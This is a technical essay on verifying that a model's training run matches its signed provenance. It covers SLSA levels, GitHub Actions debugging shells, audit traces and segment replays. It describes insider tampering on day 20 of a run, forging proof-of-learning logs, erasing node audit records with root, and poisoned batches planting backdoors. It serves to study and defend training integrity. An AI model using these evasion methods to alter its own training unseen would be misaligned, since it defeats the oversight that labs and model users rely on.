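- The cluster team promptly updates the kernel, GPU driver and container software.

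A user in this position can ruin their own training job but nobody else's. SLSA allows that risk by letting tenants modify their own build environments however they like. Its Level 3 protects well-intentioned builds but doesn't stop a producer from running a bad one.

A lab can give researchers root on a few debugging nodes and still isolate jobs on the rest of the cluster. To do so, it must give the debugging nodes separate keys, prevent them from writing to files that other jobs read, and keep them out of any large job that runs on the other nodes. OpenAI's plan of action after the Hugging Face breach included confined execution, along with network and access protections across its research infrastructure.

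If a platform gives a user a shell confined to their own job but doesn't record what they do in it, the shell still violates SLSA's guarantee about remote influence. Other tenants are safe from that user, but people who later rely on the model may not learn that its owner changed the run after launch.

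## What platform-signed provenance still proves after a manual change

People who use a model they didn't train often depend on its provenance record to know how it was made. A valid signature is good evidence that the platform wrote the record, rather than a researcher or an intruder. It is evidence that the record accurately describes how the model was made only if nothing outside the record influenced the run, and a person with a shell in the running job can influence it without leaving an entry.

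### A run that somebody changes on day 20

SLSA describes the attacker's goal using two builds. A build with external parameters P would produce an artifact with hash X, and a build with different parameters P′ would produce one with hash Y. The attacker wants provenance indicating that P produced Y. They can get it by tampering with a legitimate build, whose record will still look right, or by running an illegitimate build and falsifying its record.

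Suppose a researcher launches a 30-day training job by giving the control plane the parameters P, which consist of commit A of the training code, a dataset and a configuration file. The control plane records P and starts the job. Left alone, the job would end with checkpoint X. On day 20, a colleague with a shell in the job replaces the function that computes the loss. The job trains for the last ten days with code that no repository contains and ends with checkpoint Y instead. The platform hashes Y, puts the hash in a record next to P, and signs the record.

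The colleague has tampered with a legitimate build and never needed to touch the record. A well-meant repair would have caused the same mismatch.

Checkpoint Y passes every check in SLSA's procedure. The verifier checks the signature against a list of trusted keys, confirms that the hash matches the model file, looks up how far to trust this platform, and then compares the build type and external parameters with the expected values.

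| Field in the record | Contents in this example | Correct after day 20? |
|---|---|---|
| Output hash | Hash of checkpoint Y | Yes |
| Builder identity | The lab's training platform | Yes |
| External parameters | Commit A, dataset, configuration | Correct for the launch, but incomplete |
| Dependencies | Container image, dataset files | Correct, but the replacement function is missing |
| Start and finish times | Day 0 and day 30 | Yes |

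Every entry in the provenance is true, but it would be wrong to conclude that commit A produced checkpoint Y. The problem is that the external parameters are incomplete. The missing function doesn't in itself break the rules on dependencies, because SLSA requires only a best effort at listing them, even at its highest level.

Training fits the formula less neatly than compiling does. There may be no P′, because a launch request has no natural way to describe twenty days with one loss function and ten with another. Nobody knows X in advance either. Large training jobs often produce slightly different weights from the same inputs, so you can't tell from the hash of Y that anything unusual happened.

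After a manual change, the signed record still shows that nobody has swapped the model file since the platform signed it, and that a job launched from commit A reported this file as its output. It also narrows the search if an investigator later finds something wrong with the model. If the platform's records are sound, the fault came from the launch inputs or from something that reached the job between its start and finish times.

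The signed provenance also doesn't prove that the job produced the file. SLSA lets the tenant's own build report the output hash, and the control plane doesn't have to check that the build produced that file. Under SLSA, this counts as harmless because any build could copy an existing file to its output, and a verifier would still reject a file from the wrong source repository. That reasoning assumes that the source code determines what the build does. Someone with a shell in a job that has the right parameters could replace the final checkpoint with one trained elsewhere, and the platform would sign it as the output of P.

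### Who may write the record, and who holds the key

SLSA's Build Level 1 requires provenance to exist but not to be signed. Levels 2 and 3 restrict who can write it.

| | Build Level 2 | Build Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who generates the fields | The control plane, although tenants may supply the output's name and hash and any optional field, such as the dependencies | The control plane generates or verifies the fields, although tenants may still supply the output's name and hash |
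| Where the signing key is | It should be accessible only to the component that generates the record | It must be in a secure key store that only the build service's account can use, out of reach of the tenant's build steps |
| Protection against forgery by tenants | Some control, with no minimum strength | Strong enough that forgery requires a vulnerability most attackers couldn't exploit |
| External parameters | May be incomplete | Must be complete |

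SLSA Level 2 is meant to deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. Level 3 is supposed to prevent tampering during the build, including by insiders.

The rule on external parameters determines what a verifier can conclude from a record that doesn't mention a shell. At Level 2, the omission proves little. At Level 3, the list of parameters must be complete, meaning that outsiders had no other way to influence the build, so a verifier should be able to assume that the platform offered no unrecorded shell. The record from the day-20 example could therefore be acceptable at Level 2 but not at Level 3, even if the platform had kept its signing key perfectly secure.

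How much a verifier can rely on depends on where the person with the shell has control.

| Where a user has control after launch | Did the platform write the record? | Does the record describe the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Yes | Yes, as far as its fields go |
| Inside the job only | Yes | Not assured |
| Root on a node, with the signing system elsewhere | Yes, but it may include false reports from the node | Not assured |
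| Root on the machine that holds the key or the signing agent | Not assured | Not assured |

Whether root on a node can falsify the provenance depends on where the platform gets the information it signs. For self-hosted runners, which are build machines that tenants supply, SLSA recommends applying its security requirements to every system that contributes information to the provenance. If the control plane writes the record entirely from its own data and only sends work to the node, root on the node can't change the record's contents. But if an agent on the node reports which container image it started or which data files it found, root can falsify those reports, and the control plane will sign them.

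Anyone with the signing key can write a record for any model, including one that was never on the platform. Keeping the key in a hardware security module prevents copying, but an intruder with root on a machine allowed to request signatures could still request one for a false record. Other teams' models also come into doubt, because a verifier can't distinguish genuine records from forged ones signed with the same key. SLSA recommends transparency logs (lists of signatures that nobody can edit unnoticed) or trusted timestamps to make a compromised key easier to detect and deal with. A record is still credible if a log shows that it existed before the intruder arrived.

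OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a slide deck from a software security group, proposes a practical test for Level 3, asking whether an attacker who has fully compromised a build job can still produce a trusted attestation (a signed statement about the output). The slides list signing inside the job as one of the main reasons platforms get stuck at Level 2, and propose moving signing outside the job. A training platform would need to do this to pass the test, but it wouldn't be enough. The colleague in the example didn't need to forge anything, because the platform itself signed the altered model.

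### A debugging shell in GitHub Actions

GitHub Actions, a service that many software projects use to run their builds, is a small example of the same problem. A workflow file in the project's repository lists the build steps, and GitHub can run them on a fresh virtual machine. The project can add a step that creates a signed provenance record, which GitHub calls an artifact attestation.

Lewis reproduces a complete provenance record in *Understanding GitHub Artifact Attestations*. Its external parameters are the repository, the branch and the path of the workflow file. It also gives the exact commit, the event that started the job and the type of machine. It doesn't list the job's steps, so a reader has to open the workflow file at that commit to learn what the job did.

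A step in that file can open a shell. *Debug your GitHub Actions by using tmate* (mxschmitt) provides a ready-made step that lets a user log in to the machine running the workflow. The workflow can continue after the session ends. Willison (2020) tried it in a workflow that only fetched his project's code and opened the session. He started the workflow with a button on GitHub's website, and the log displayed a web link and an SSH command. Running the command logged him in to the machine, which held his project's files. He ended the session by creating a file called "continue".

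If later steps in the same job build and attest a program, they run on a machine that somebody has just been using by hand. The provenance record can be genuine, and it leads to a workflow file that names the debugging tool. A careful reader could tell from this that a shell could have been open during the build, but not whether anyone connected, how long they stayed or what they typed. The log in Willison's example shows how to connect, but it isn't part of the provenance.

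Willison also gives a version that opens a shell only if the tests have failed and somebody started the workflow manually. The provenance includes the event that started the workflow, so a verifier can check whether it was started manually. It doesn't include the test result, so the verifier can't tell from the record whether the shell opened.

Provenance can omit even inputs that pass through the platform. Some workflows take values that a user enters when starting them, such as compiler options. Attestations at one time didn't include these values, which led to a feature request on GitHub to add them to the external parameters. Lewis warned that an attacker could use such inputs to change a build without leaving a trace. Values entered in a form are easier to record than what a person does in a shell.

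The signing key is also exposed in the basic setup, because the signing step runs on the same virtual machine as the project's other steps. The signing step gets a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, an open-source signing project, and signs the record with the matching private key. Someone with a shell on that machine might take the key and sign a fabricated record.

GitHub's design limits the damage from a shell session, which puts the authorship of the record in doubt but not that of the certificate. The certificate contains the repository, commit and workflow, taken from an identity token that GitHub issues and the job can't alter. GitHub's verification tool checks these details in the certificate rather than relying on the text of the record. The certificate is also valid for only ten minutes. According to Lewis, the arrangement meets only Level 2, because the build steps could reach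 the key, but it has some of the benefits of Level 3.

On its blog, GitHub recommends that projects aiming for Level 3 sign their builds in a reusable workflow, a shared set of steps that runs on a separate machine. This protects the signing key, but in the post's example the reusable workflow only signs a hash it receives from the job that builds the file. A person with a shell in the build job could alter the file before the job hashes it, and the separate machine would sign the altered version's hash. The example therefore doesn't support the post's conclusion that neither the source code nor the developer who starts the build can alter the build process.

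GitHub's *Artifact attestations* page describes a better arrangement, in which the whole build runs in a reusable workflow that the organisation has vetted. Developers can't add a debugging shell to the build without changing the shared file, and verifiers can refuse anything built another way. A lab could do the same for important training runs by requiring a launch script that opens no shell and that no researcher can edit alone. The script would control only what the job itself opens, so the lab would still have to restrict logins through the scheduler and the nodes.

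### When the job itself asks for the shell

A researcher could reasonably object that Willison's debugging step breaks no rule, since SLSA allows outside influence that the build requests. The workflow's author asked for the shell, and GitHub didn't provide the connection. The specification even lets a build call a remote execution service outside the platform's trust boundary.

In the formula, the shell is then part of P. A job with these parameters can produce X, Y or almost any other model, depending on what the person types. A record that ties P to Y is accurate, but the reader learns very little from it because P no longer determines what the job does.

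SLSA's threat examples are stricter. In one, a fictional build service lets project owners debug their builds over SSH, and an attacker with an owner's account uses this to alter a build in progress. Under SLSA's solution, Level 3 provenance lists the attacker's "access and/or actions" as external parameters. These would differ from the expected values, so the artifact would fail verification.

The phrase "access and/or actions" doesn't specify how much the platform must record. A record of access could be a single line with a name and a time, while a record of actions could include every command. Elsewhere, SLSA discourages listing commands as external parameters, because they change from build to build and a verifier can't know in advance what they should be. Recording access would be enough for the example's solution, since any session would make verification fail.

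That rule is sensible for most software, because the team can build again without the shell, but it is much harder to apply to training. A 30-day run on 16,384 GPUs uses about 11.8 million GPU-hours, and few labs would discard the result because an engineer logged in once to diagnose a hang. SLSA lets verifiers accept a range of values for a parameter if every value in the range is known to be safe. But a record that somebody opened a shell doesn't distinguish reading a list of function calls from replacing the loss function, so a verifier also needs a record of what changed to accept some sessions and reject others.

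In another SLSA example, the platform's on-call engineers can log in to build machines to fix urgent problems, and an attacker uses this access to modify a build. SLSA doesn't require the provenance to record this session because the engineers are admins, though it would if a tenant had typed the same commands. Consumers have to decide whether they trust the platform's controls on its own staff. A lab that classifies its researchers as admins could leave all their sessions out of the provenance and arguably still follow the specification.

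A lab could make its provenance more informative by following SLSA's rule on builder identities. If a platform has several modes with different security properties, each mode must have its own identity in the provenance and should have its own signer. A lab could have one identity for jobs that nobody can enter after launch and another for jobs that allow shells. Verifiers could then tell the two apart without reading logs. The lab could still allow shells in research runs and require the stricter mode for models it plans to release.

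### What attestation of the starting environment adds

Ordinary provenance also relies on the build machine having been in the right state when the job began. SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft with three levels above zero, describes how a platform could provide evidence of this.

| Level | What the platform shows | What a verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The image, or template, for the build environment has signed provenance | The build platform and the machines beneath it |
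| 2 | The environment booted into the expected state | The host software that starts it |
| 3 | The host also booted into the expected state | The hardware |

Level 2 works by measurement, which here means hashing parts of the system as it starts:

1. The image's producer publishes signed reference hashes for the bootloader, the kernel, the root file system and the platform's agent.
2. When the environment boots, the host measures the same parts. On a virtual machine, this uses a virtual version of a TPM, a security chip that stores and signs measurements.
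3. The build platform requests the signed measurements, called a quote, and compares them with the reference hashes before it sends the job.
4. The agent signs a statement that ties the quote to that particular job.

For the 30-day run, platform-signed provenance would be good evidence about day 0. It would rule out, for example, an image that already contained an altered copy of PyTorch. If every restart created a new environment, the platform could repeat the measurement each time. But the measurement wouldn't detect the colleague's change on day 20, because the debugger altered memory after the system had booted. It also wouldn't cover code the job loads from shared storage unless the platform measured those files separately.

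The draft assumes full trust in the software that comes with the image or that somebody installs while the environment is running. It warns that malicious software with privileged access inside the environment might get around the protections. A person with a root shell there has the same access.

The draft normally treats the control plane as trusted, but it also considers letting tenants check the environment through a third party so that they don't have to trust the control plane. For that to work, the control plane must have no back-door access to the environment, such as SSH. Similarly, Level 2's protection against stolen admin credentials depends on disabling the maintenance agents that cloud providers often use for remote access to a virtual machine. In both cases, a correct measurement at boot is not enough if somebody can get in afterwards.

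Measurement could still help a verifier rule out some kinds of access. If the hash matches an image with no SSH server, no SSH server from the image was waiting for connections when the job began. This wouldn't rule out a Kubernetes exec session, which comes in through the node and doesn't need a server inside the container.

The draft is inconsistent about how much Level 3 covers. Its overview says Level 3 provides evidence of the environment's integrity for its whole lifetime, but the detailed requirements only call for checks on the state before the build starts. The overview's claim makes more sense for attacks from outside the environment. In practice, Level 3 requires a confidential virtual machine, in which the processor encrypts the memory and protects it from the host. Someone with root on the node then could not use a debugger to alter the job's memory from outside, but someone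 with a shell inside the virtual machine still could. The draft names AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX as processor technologies for this. A training job would need similar protection for its GPUs, which hold the weights.

A later version of the draft may add a fourth level, with hardware-backed integrity checks while the build is running. This is the level that would address a change on day 20, but it would be difficult to apply to training. A checker could confirm that the interpreter's machine code is unchanged, but a Python program's functions and settings are in ordinary writable memory. Training also changes much of its data at every step, so the checker would have to distinguish a manual change to the learning rate from a scheduled one.

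In late November 2026, SLSA's *Current activities* page still listed the track as a draft whose requirements could change significantly. The draft also lacks the parts most relevant to large training jobs. Its section on distributed builds is a placeholder, and support for bare-metal machines may come in a later version. A lab can adopt the methods now, but can't yet claim to meet a published level.

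### Model signatures, tracker logs and training claims

Labs can publish evidence about a model beyond the platform's provenance. How much that evidence adds depends on when it was created and who could have written it.

A model signature is the simplest kind. The publisher hashes the weights and signs the hash, usually after training has finished. SLSA describes a plain signature as a single bit of information whose meaning the signer and verifier have to agree on separately. For a published model, it normally means that the key holder released this exact file. That protects users from copies altered in transit, but the altered checkpoint from the day-20 example would also get a valid signature.

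Experiment trackers cover the period that signatures and provenance leave out, because they collect values such as the loss and learning rate from the training job as it runs. If an engineer lowers the learning rate on day 20 and the job reports the value it is actually using, the tracker's log will show the change. For honest manual changes, this log may be more informative than the signed provenance.

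The log is much weaker evidence when there is a saboteur, who can make the training process send false entries. It helps to keep the log on a server that the researchers can't administer and that doesn't allow edits to old entries. An intruder who arrived on day 20 could then falsify new entries but not those from the first 19 days.

Tan and colleagues propose a more complete set of training claims, signed through Sigstore and bound to the model's hash so that nobody could attach one model's claims to another. Replacing the loss function on day 20 would affect their six types of claim differently.

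| Type of claim | When the information is first available | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Data, including versions and sampling rules | Launch | Still correct |
| Code, including configuration and commits | Launch | No longer a full description |
| Software packages and container image | Launch | Still correct for the image, but not for the code in memory |
| Optimizer settings, batch size and seeds | Launch | Still correct |
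| Accelerators and drivers | Launch | Still correct |
| Start and end times, log checksum and output hashes | During the run and at the end | Correct, but without a description of the change |

The log checksum is a verifier's only evidence about the middle of the run. It can show that the log hasn't been edited since the checksum was computed, but not that the original entries were true.

Tan and colleagues propose storing the optimizer settings and hardware details as hashes, which keeps them confidential but lets anyone who already has the values confirm them. But if the job updated the hash after a manual change, a verifier would see only that the new hash didn't match the expected one, not which setting had changed or by how much.

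The proposal also doesn't specify whether the platform or the training job should fill in the claims. If the platform's control plane copies them from the launch request, researchers can't easily falsify them, but a manual change makes them out of date. If the job reports them when it finishes, they can include the change, but somebody with a shell can also falsify them. SLSA describes a similar limit in its own format, where provenance tends to be coarse because the trusted control plane generates it.

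Tan and colleagues would use the claims at a "promotion gate", a checkpoint that allows, quarantines or blocks a model before it enters a trusted environment. The gate is meant to deal with forged or missing provenance, among other threats. The day-20 model's claims are present and its signature is genuine, so the gate would probably let it through. Tan and colleagues accept that static checks can't reliably find subtle backdoors. Their paper describes how they would test the gate but reports no results yet.

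Labeling each claim with the system that wrote it would be a practical improvement. SLSA already recommends that platforms document which provenance fields come from the tenant without verification. If a model's provenance separated the control plane's record of the launch from the job's record of later changes, a verifier could decide how much to trust each one.

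## Detecting a change and checking a run by repeating it

Someone who doubts that a training record is complete can look for traces of a manual change, or repeat part of the training and compare the results. Traces are easy to collect and can help identify who made the change, but that person may be able to erase them. Repeating part of the training takes many GPUs, but it can reveal a change that nobody logged.

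### Traces of the change

| Trace | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel audit log | The time, account and target of each ptrace call | What the caller wrote, and other routes into memory unless they have their own rules |
| Python audit event | The path of a script that the interpreter is about to run for a debugger | Who requested the script, what it contained, and any change made with gdb |
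| File-integrity measurement | A hash of each file when a program opens it | Changes in memory |
| Session log | Who logged in and when, and in some systems what they typed | What a script did after the user started it |
| Comparison of replicas | Which copies of the weights differ when they should be identical | Any change that reaches all copies equally |

Linux's audit system can log any system call an administrator selects. Each entry records the account the user first logged in with, even if they have since become root, so investigators can distinguish engineers who share root access. But a rule for ptrace doesn't cover the other routes into a process's memory, process_vm_writev and the memory file. For process_vm_writev, the log contains the address of the new data but not the data. An investigator could therefore see that an engineer wrote to a rank's memory at 14:03, but not whether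 this changed the learning rate. Profilers need the same access as debuggers, so the log of a busy cluster may also contain thousands of harmless entries.

Galindo Salgado and colleagues argue that both system monitoring and Python's audit hooks can detect any use of the new debugging interface. But in their sample code, the interpreter raises the audit event before it opens the script, so a hook that saves a copy of the script could save a different version from the one that runs. The script also runs in the same process as the hook, so it could interfere with the hook's later reports.

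The kernel can also hash each file before a program reads it and add the hash to a running total in the node's TPM. Even root can't remove a hash from that total without rebooting, so this is the best protected of the local traces. If the kernel's hashing rules cover Python source files and somebody compares the hashes with the expected ones, the comparison would reveal an altered PyTorch file once the job next imported it.

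Session logs are easier to read but less complete. A terminal recording may show that a user ran a script called fix.py, but the file may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone investigates. When a user opens a shell with Kubernetes' exec command, the control plane can log the user, the container and the first command, but not what the user types afterwards.

A mismatch between replicas is the only one of these traces that comes from the model itself. Each rank hashes its weights, which can be done quickly, and the job checks that all copies of the same piece of the model match. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) hashed the weights and optimizer state of an eight-billion-parameter model in about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 processor. A faulty chip can cause a mismatch as well as a manual change. A gradient altered before averaging causes no mismatch, because every copy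 receives the same averaged gradient.

Anyone with root on the node can interfere with nearly all of these records by deleting audit rules, stopping the logging service, editing old entries or replacing the software that hashes the weights. Administrators can lock the audit rules until the next reboot, but root can still edit log files on the node's disk. The node can also send each entry immediately to a machine that its root user can't administer. As with an experiment tracker's log, this protects only the entries that have already arrived, but those often include the login and the switch to root. If nodes also send a regular signal that logging is working, the cluster team knows which node to check when the signal stops, although network faults can stop it too.

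A job could also report statistics about its own training, which a verifier could check for anomalies. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested this on small models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. One statistic is the square of the average gradient entry divided by the average squared entry. If an attacker flips the sign of a random share s of the entries, the average shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2s while the squares stay the same, so the statistic falls to

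(1 − 2s)²

of its normal value. Flipping 30 per cent of the signs cuts it to 16 per cent, and the check caught every such run. Flipping 10 per cent cuts it only to 64 per cent, and the check missed most of those runs.

False reports fooled the check much more easily. Some simulated cheats skipped part of the training and submitted slightly altered copies of earlier, genuine statistics. None of the detectors distinguished these runs from honest ones much better than chance. Statistics from a job are therefore weak evidence that it did the computation, and a verifier who wants better evidence has to repeat some of that computation.

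### How a replay works

A replay repeats one segment of the run, the stretch between two saved checkpoints:

1. The verifier loads the first checkpoint, including the optimizer state, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators.
2. The verifier installs the declared code and fetches the declared data.
3. The program trains for the same number of steps as the original job did.
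4. The verifier compares the resulting weights with those in the second checkpoint.

Nguyen and colleagues measure the mismatch as

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖,

where w is the starting weights, w′ is the saved result and ŵ is the replayed result. The bars mean the length of the difference, taken over all the weights together. If e is 0, the replay matches exactly. If e is 1, the saved result is as far off as if the job had never trained on that segment.

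In the 30-day run described earlier, a colleague replaced the loss function on day 20 and the change stayed in place until the end. If a verifier replayed the run with the official code, segments from before the change would match and all later ones would fail, so the verifier could find the first bad segment by repeatedly halving the range. With 1,000 segments, this takes about ten replays. Halving doesn't work for a change that somebody reversed after an hour. Each replay starts from a saved checkpoint, which already includes the effects of earlier changes, so only the segments covering that hour would fail.

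### Why honest replays differ

Computers store most fractions approximately and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Going from left to right, it rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

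A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads and combines the partial results, and the order of addition can change the rounded total. Different GPU models split the work differently, and on a single GPU the order can depend on which threads finish first. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other reasons results differ between platforms. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Different platforms also produce different random numbers from the same seed. The "deterministic mode" in common training frameworks makes a program repeatable on the same machine, but not on a different kind of GPU.

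These tiny differences grow during training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, trained a small image classifier twice with the same starting weights and data order. After 200 passes through the data, the two versions were 96 per cent as far apart as two models trained independently. When they replayed one step at a time from saved weights, the difference was about 0.1 per cent. Deterministic mode reduced the difference over a whole run to 57 per cent, but it slowed training and didn't help with a larger classifier.

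Segments therefore have to be short, which requires many checkpoints. Storing 1,000 checkpoints as large as those of the Allen Institute's 166.7-billion-parameter model takes about two petabytes.

### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

Jia and colleagues proposed a way to settle disputes over who trained a model. A thief may have the final weights but not a record of the steps that produced them, so the real owner can publish a log containing the weights at regular intervals, the examples used at each step, hashes of those examples, and the settings. To save time, the verifier replays only the few largest weight changes in each pass through the data, and rejects the log if any result differs from the logged weights by more than a set tolerance. Honest steps are usually small, so Jia and colleagues expected a forger's shortcuts to be among the largest changes. They argued that forging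 a log would take at least as much work as training the model.

Zhang and colleagues soon found a way to forge a proof with less computation, which Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) analyse in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. The forger invents a starting point and places fake checkpoints on a line from there to the stolen weights, with each gap smaller than the verifier's tolerance. The forger then alters the training examples so that they barely move the weights. When the verifier replays a segment, the weights stay almost where they started, which is close enough to the next fake checkpoint to pass.

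Fang and colleagues found that this attack needs loose settings, such as 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10 per cent, and that a verifier can defeat it by using shorter segments. But they also developed attacks that worked under different settings with a fraction of the computation. One weakness is that the verifier checks the largest updates, so a forger who knows this rule can control which updates it replays. The other is the tolerance, since *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the test reduces all the weights to a single distance, so several different checkpoints can pass.

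These attacks forge the log of a run that never happened. On a training cluster, the platform can save and hash checkpoints while the job runs, so an insider would normally have to alter a real run instead. The insider could still exploit the same weaknesses by keeping a change within the tolerance or making it in a segment that the verifier is unlikely to check.

### Checking the training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed checks that take little enough computation to run on every segment. They found that a language model does unusually well on examples it has just trained on, and that this advantage gradually fades. If a job used the declared data in a segment, the advantage should appear at the next checkpoint. The verifier measures it on about 1 per cent of the examples, without retraining.

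The main tests used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. The new checks took about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the training. The checks exposed logs pieced together from two different runs, fake checkpoints placed between real ones, and segments in which some of the data had been secretly left out.

Choi and colleagues also calculate the seed from a hash of the dataset and a number that the trainer chooses. Changing a single example then reorders the whole dataset, so a cheat can't design false data to fit a known order.

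Secretly added data is harder to find, because the verifier can't test examples that nobody declared. Replaying the right segment revealed added data even when it made up only 5 per cent of the segment and came from a different source. The verifier could look for unusually large weight changes to choose which segment to replay. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods miss small additions to a few segments and small edits to the weights, either of which could plant a backdoor. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the training data doesn't exist in advance.

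### Making replays exact

If two honest runs always gave identical weights, the verifier would need no tolerance and could compare short hashes instead of whole checkpoints. One way to make the weights identical is to calculate with extra digits and then round them off, since the differences between GPUs begin in the last digits. This method fails when a value lies near a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, the results round to 2 and 3.

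Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, solved this by having the trainer record which way it rounded such values, so that an auditor on a different GPU could round them the same way. With three types of NVIDIA GPU, they got identical weights when training an image classifier with 23 million parameters and fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times.

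Storage is the bigger obstacle. The compressed rounding log for GPT-2 took about 20 MB per step of 512 tokens, or roughly 40 kB per token. At that rate, a trillion-token run would need about 40 petabytes even for this small model. Auditors needed only about 20 of the recorded decisions per step, but nobody can yet predict which ones. The method also hasn't been adapted to distributed training.

Arun and colleagues avoid the log by using RepOps, their library that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. It slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30 per cent, and slowed the training of a Llama model with about a billion parameters by around 60 per cent on an A100 GPU.

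They designed it for a client who gives the same job to two or more outside companies. If the results differ, the companies compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the first training step where they disagree, and then the first operation within that step. A referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. The client gets the correct result if at least one company is honest. But the model has to be trained at least twice, which few developers could afford for their largest models. Mathematical proofs of correct computation would avoid the second run, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computing power as the computation itself.

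A lab that replays segments on its own cluster only needs training to be repeatable on the same hardware. According to *DASH* (2026), this kind of deterministic training is becoming standard practice in industry. However, making attention, one of the main operations in a language model, deterministic can reduce the data it processes per second by up to 37.9 per cent. *DASH* made the backward part of deterministic attention up to 1.28 times as fast by scheduling the work better.

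The largest demonstration so far is Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that the company Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of the arithmetic, the data and the exchanges between GPUs, so an auditor can repeat a step of the 48-GPU run on a single NVIDIA or Apple GPU, or on a CPU, and get exactly the same bits. Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for every step, and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

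Training was about five times slower than with ordinary PyTorch, so a 30-day run would take about five months. Hashing the state added about six seconds to every step. Donaghy and colleagues hope to reduce this by hashing on the GPU. They used 8-bit numbers because exact 16-bit arithmetic was even slower, and the final loss was about 0.2 higher than in a comparable 16-bit run.

Donaghy and colleagues say their hashes prove the model was trained exactly as declared, but this holds only for steps that somebody has replayed. At the speeds they report, one H100 GPU would take about 15 minutes to replay each step and more than two years to replay the whole run. They therefore propose that many volunteers each check a few steps.

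Reinforcement learning is harder to replay because the model generates some of its own training data. A replay must either reproduce that text exactly or load a saved copy. The text can change with the number of requests the system handles at once. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that removes this dependence with an overhead of about 34 per cent, and a project that extended it to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. The text can also change with the number of GPUs that share each calculation. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents routines that give the same bits regardless of that number.

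### Setting a better tolerance

Exact arithmetic takes enough extra compute that some researchers prefer to measure the noise and allow for it. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the same honest training on ten types of GPU and recorded how much the gradients differed. During an audit, the verifier replays a segment, calculates gradients from both the replayed and the saved weights, and rejects the segment if the gradients differ by more than three times the range found in honest training.

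Su and colleagues compare gradients because clipping and other parts of the update can keep a deviation from showing in the weights. They also check the whole distribution of differences, since a single distance can miss a large change to a few entries. When the trainer fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the verifier could replay segments of 2,000 steps, so the trainer had to keep far fewer checkpoints. The system added 14.3 per cent to the computation, not counting the initial measurements. It rejected at most 1.1 per cent of honest segments, even with a tolerance measured on a different dataset.

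All the attacks that Su and colleagues tried failed, whereas proof-of-learning and the memorization checks each let some through. But they tested fine-tuning that changes only some of the model's parameters, and they exclude attacks aimed directly at the optimizer's state, which somebody with a debugger could carry out.

### How many segments to replay

Replaying everything costs as much as training again, so verifiers usually choose segments at random. If a share s of the segments contains a detectable change and the verifier replays k of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

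1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

For a run with 1,000 segments, of which the verifier replays 50, this gives:

| Altered segments | Chance of replaying at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | about 40% |
| 50 | about 92% |

Random sampling is much better at catching long-lasting changes than short ones. The replaced loss function in the 30-day example affected a third of the run, so replaying ten random segments would have about a 98 per cent chance of catching it. If only one segment had been altered, the verifier would have to replay 950 of the 1,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The few poisoned batches that put a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' model could easily fit into one segment.

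For a 30-day run on 16,384 GPUs, 50 replays would use about 590,000 GPU-hours, so adding many more random ones soon takes a lot of compute. It makes more sense to use the traces to choose which segments to replay. The verifier could replay every segment in which somebody opened a shell, the logging stopped or the weights changed unusually fast, plus some random segments in case the logs are incomplete.

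The trainer must not be able to predict which segments will be replayed, so Nguyen and colleagues choose them at random only after the trainer has committed to hashes of the checkpoints. They note that revealing the choices gradually during training is also unsafe, because once the trainer knows the last one, it can cheat for the rest of the run. In their tests, 10 per cent of a run was fabricated and the verifier replayed ten segments. The formula predicts that about 35 per cent of such runs would escape detection, and between 31 and 49 per cent did.

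### What a matching replay leaves open

A replay tests whether the declared code and data produce the saved result. If the declared code contains a backdoor, a correct replay will reproduce the backdoor and match the saved result. A replay can also reproduce tampering by accident if the verifier reuses the cluster's software. At ByteDance, replaying a job inside a container with an altered PyTorch file could have repeated the alleged sabotage. The verifier should therefore install the software from an independent source.

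The replayed segments also have to come from the run that produced the released model. Nguyen and colleagues note that, in their current design, someone could cheat by submitting honest segments from one run and the final model from another. To prevent this, each segment must start from exactly the state where the previous one ended, and the last must end with the released model. This check also exposes an edit made to a checkpoint file between two segments, because the edited file no longer matches the end of the earlier segment.

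A mismatch between the original run and the repeat could come from sabotage, a well-meant repair that nobody recorded, or a chip that silently made an error. Repeating the segment on other machines can show whether the verifier's own hardware was at fault, but not what happened in the original run.

When the replay isn't exact, a result within the tolerance may still hide a real change. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a job trained for only 35 of a segment's 50 steps. The mismatch was 0.58, but the tolerance for that model was 0.65, so the segment passed. The tolerance was wide because the GPU's results varied between honest runs.

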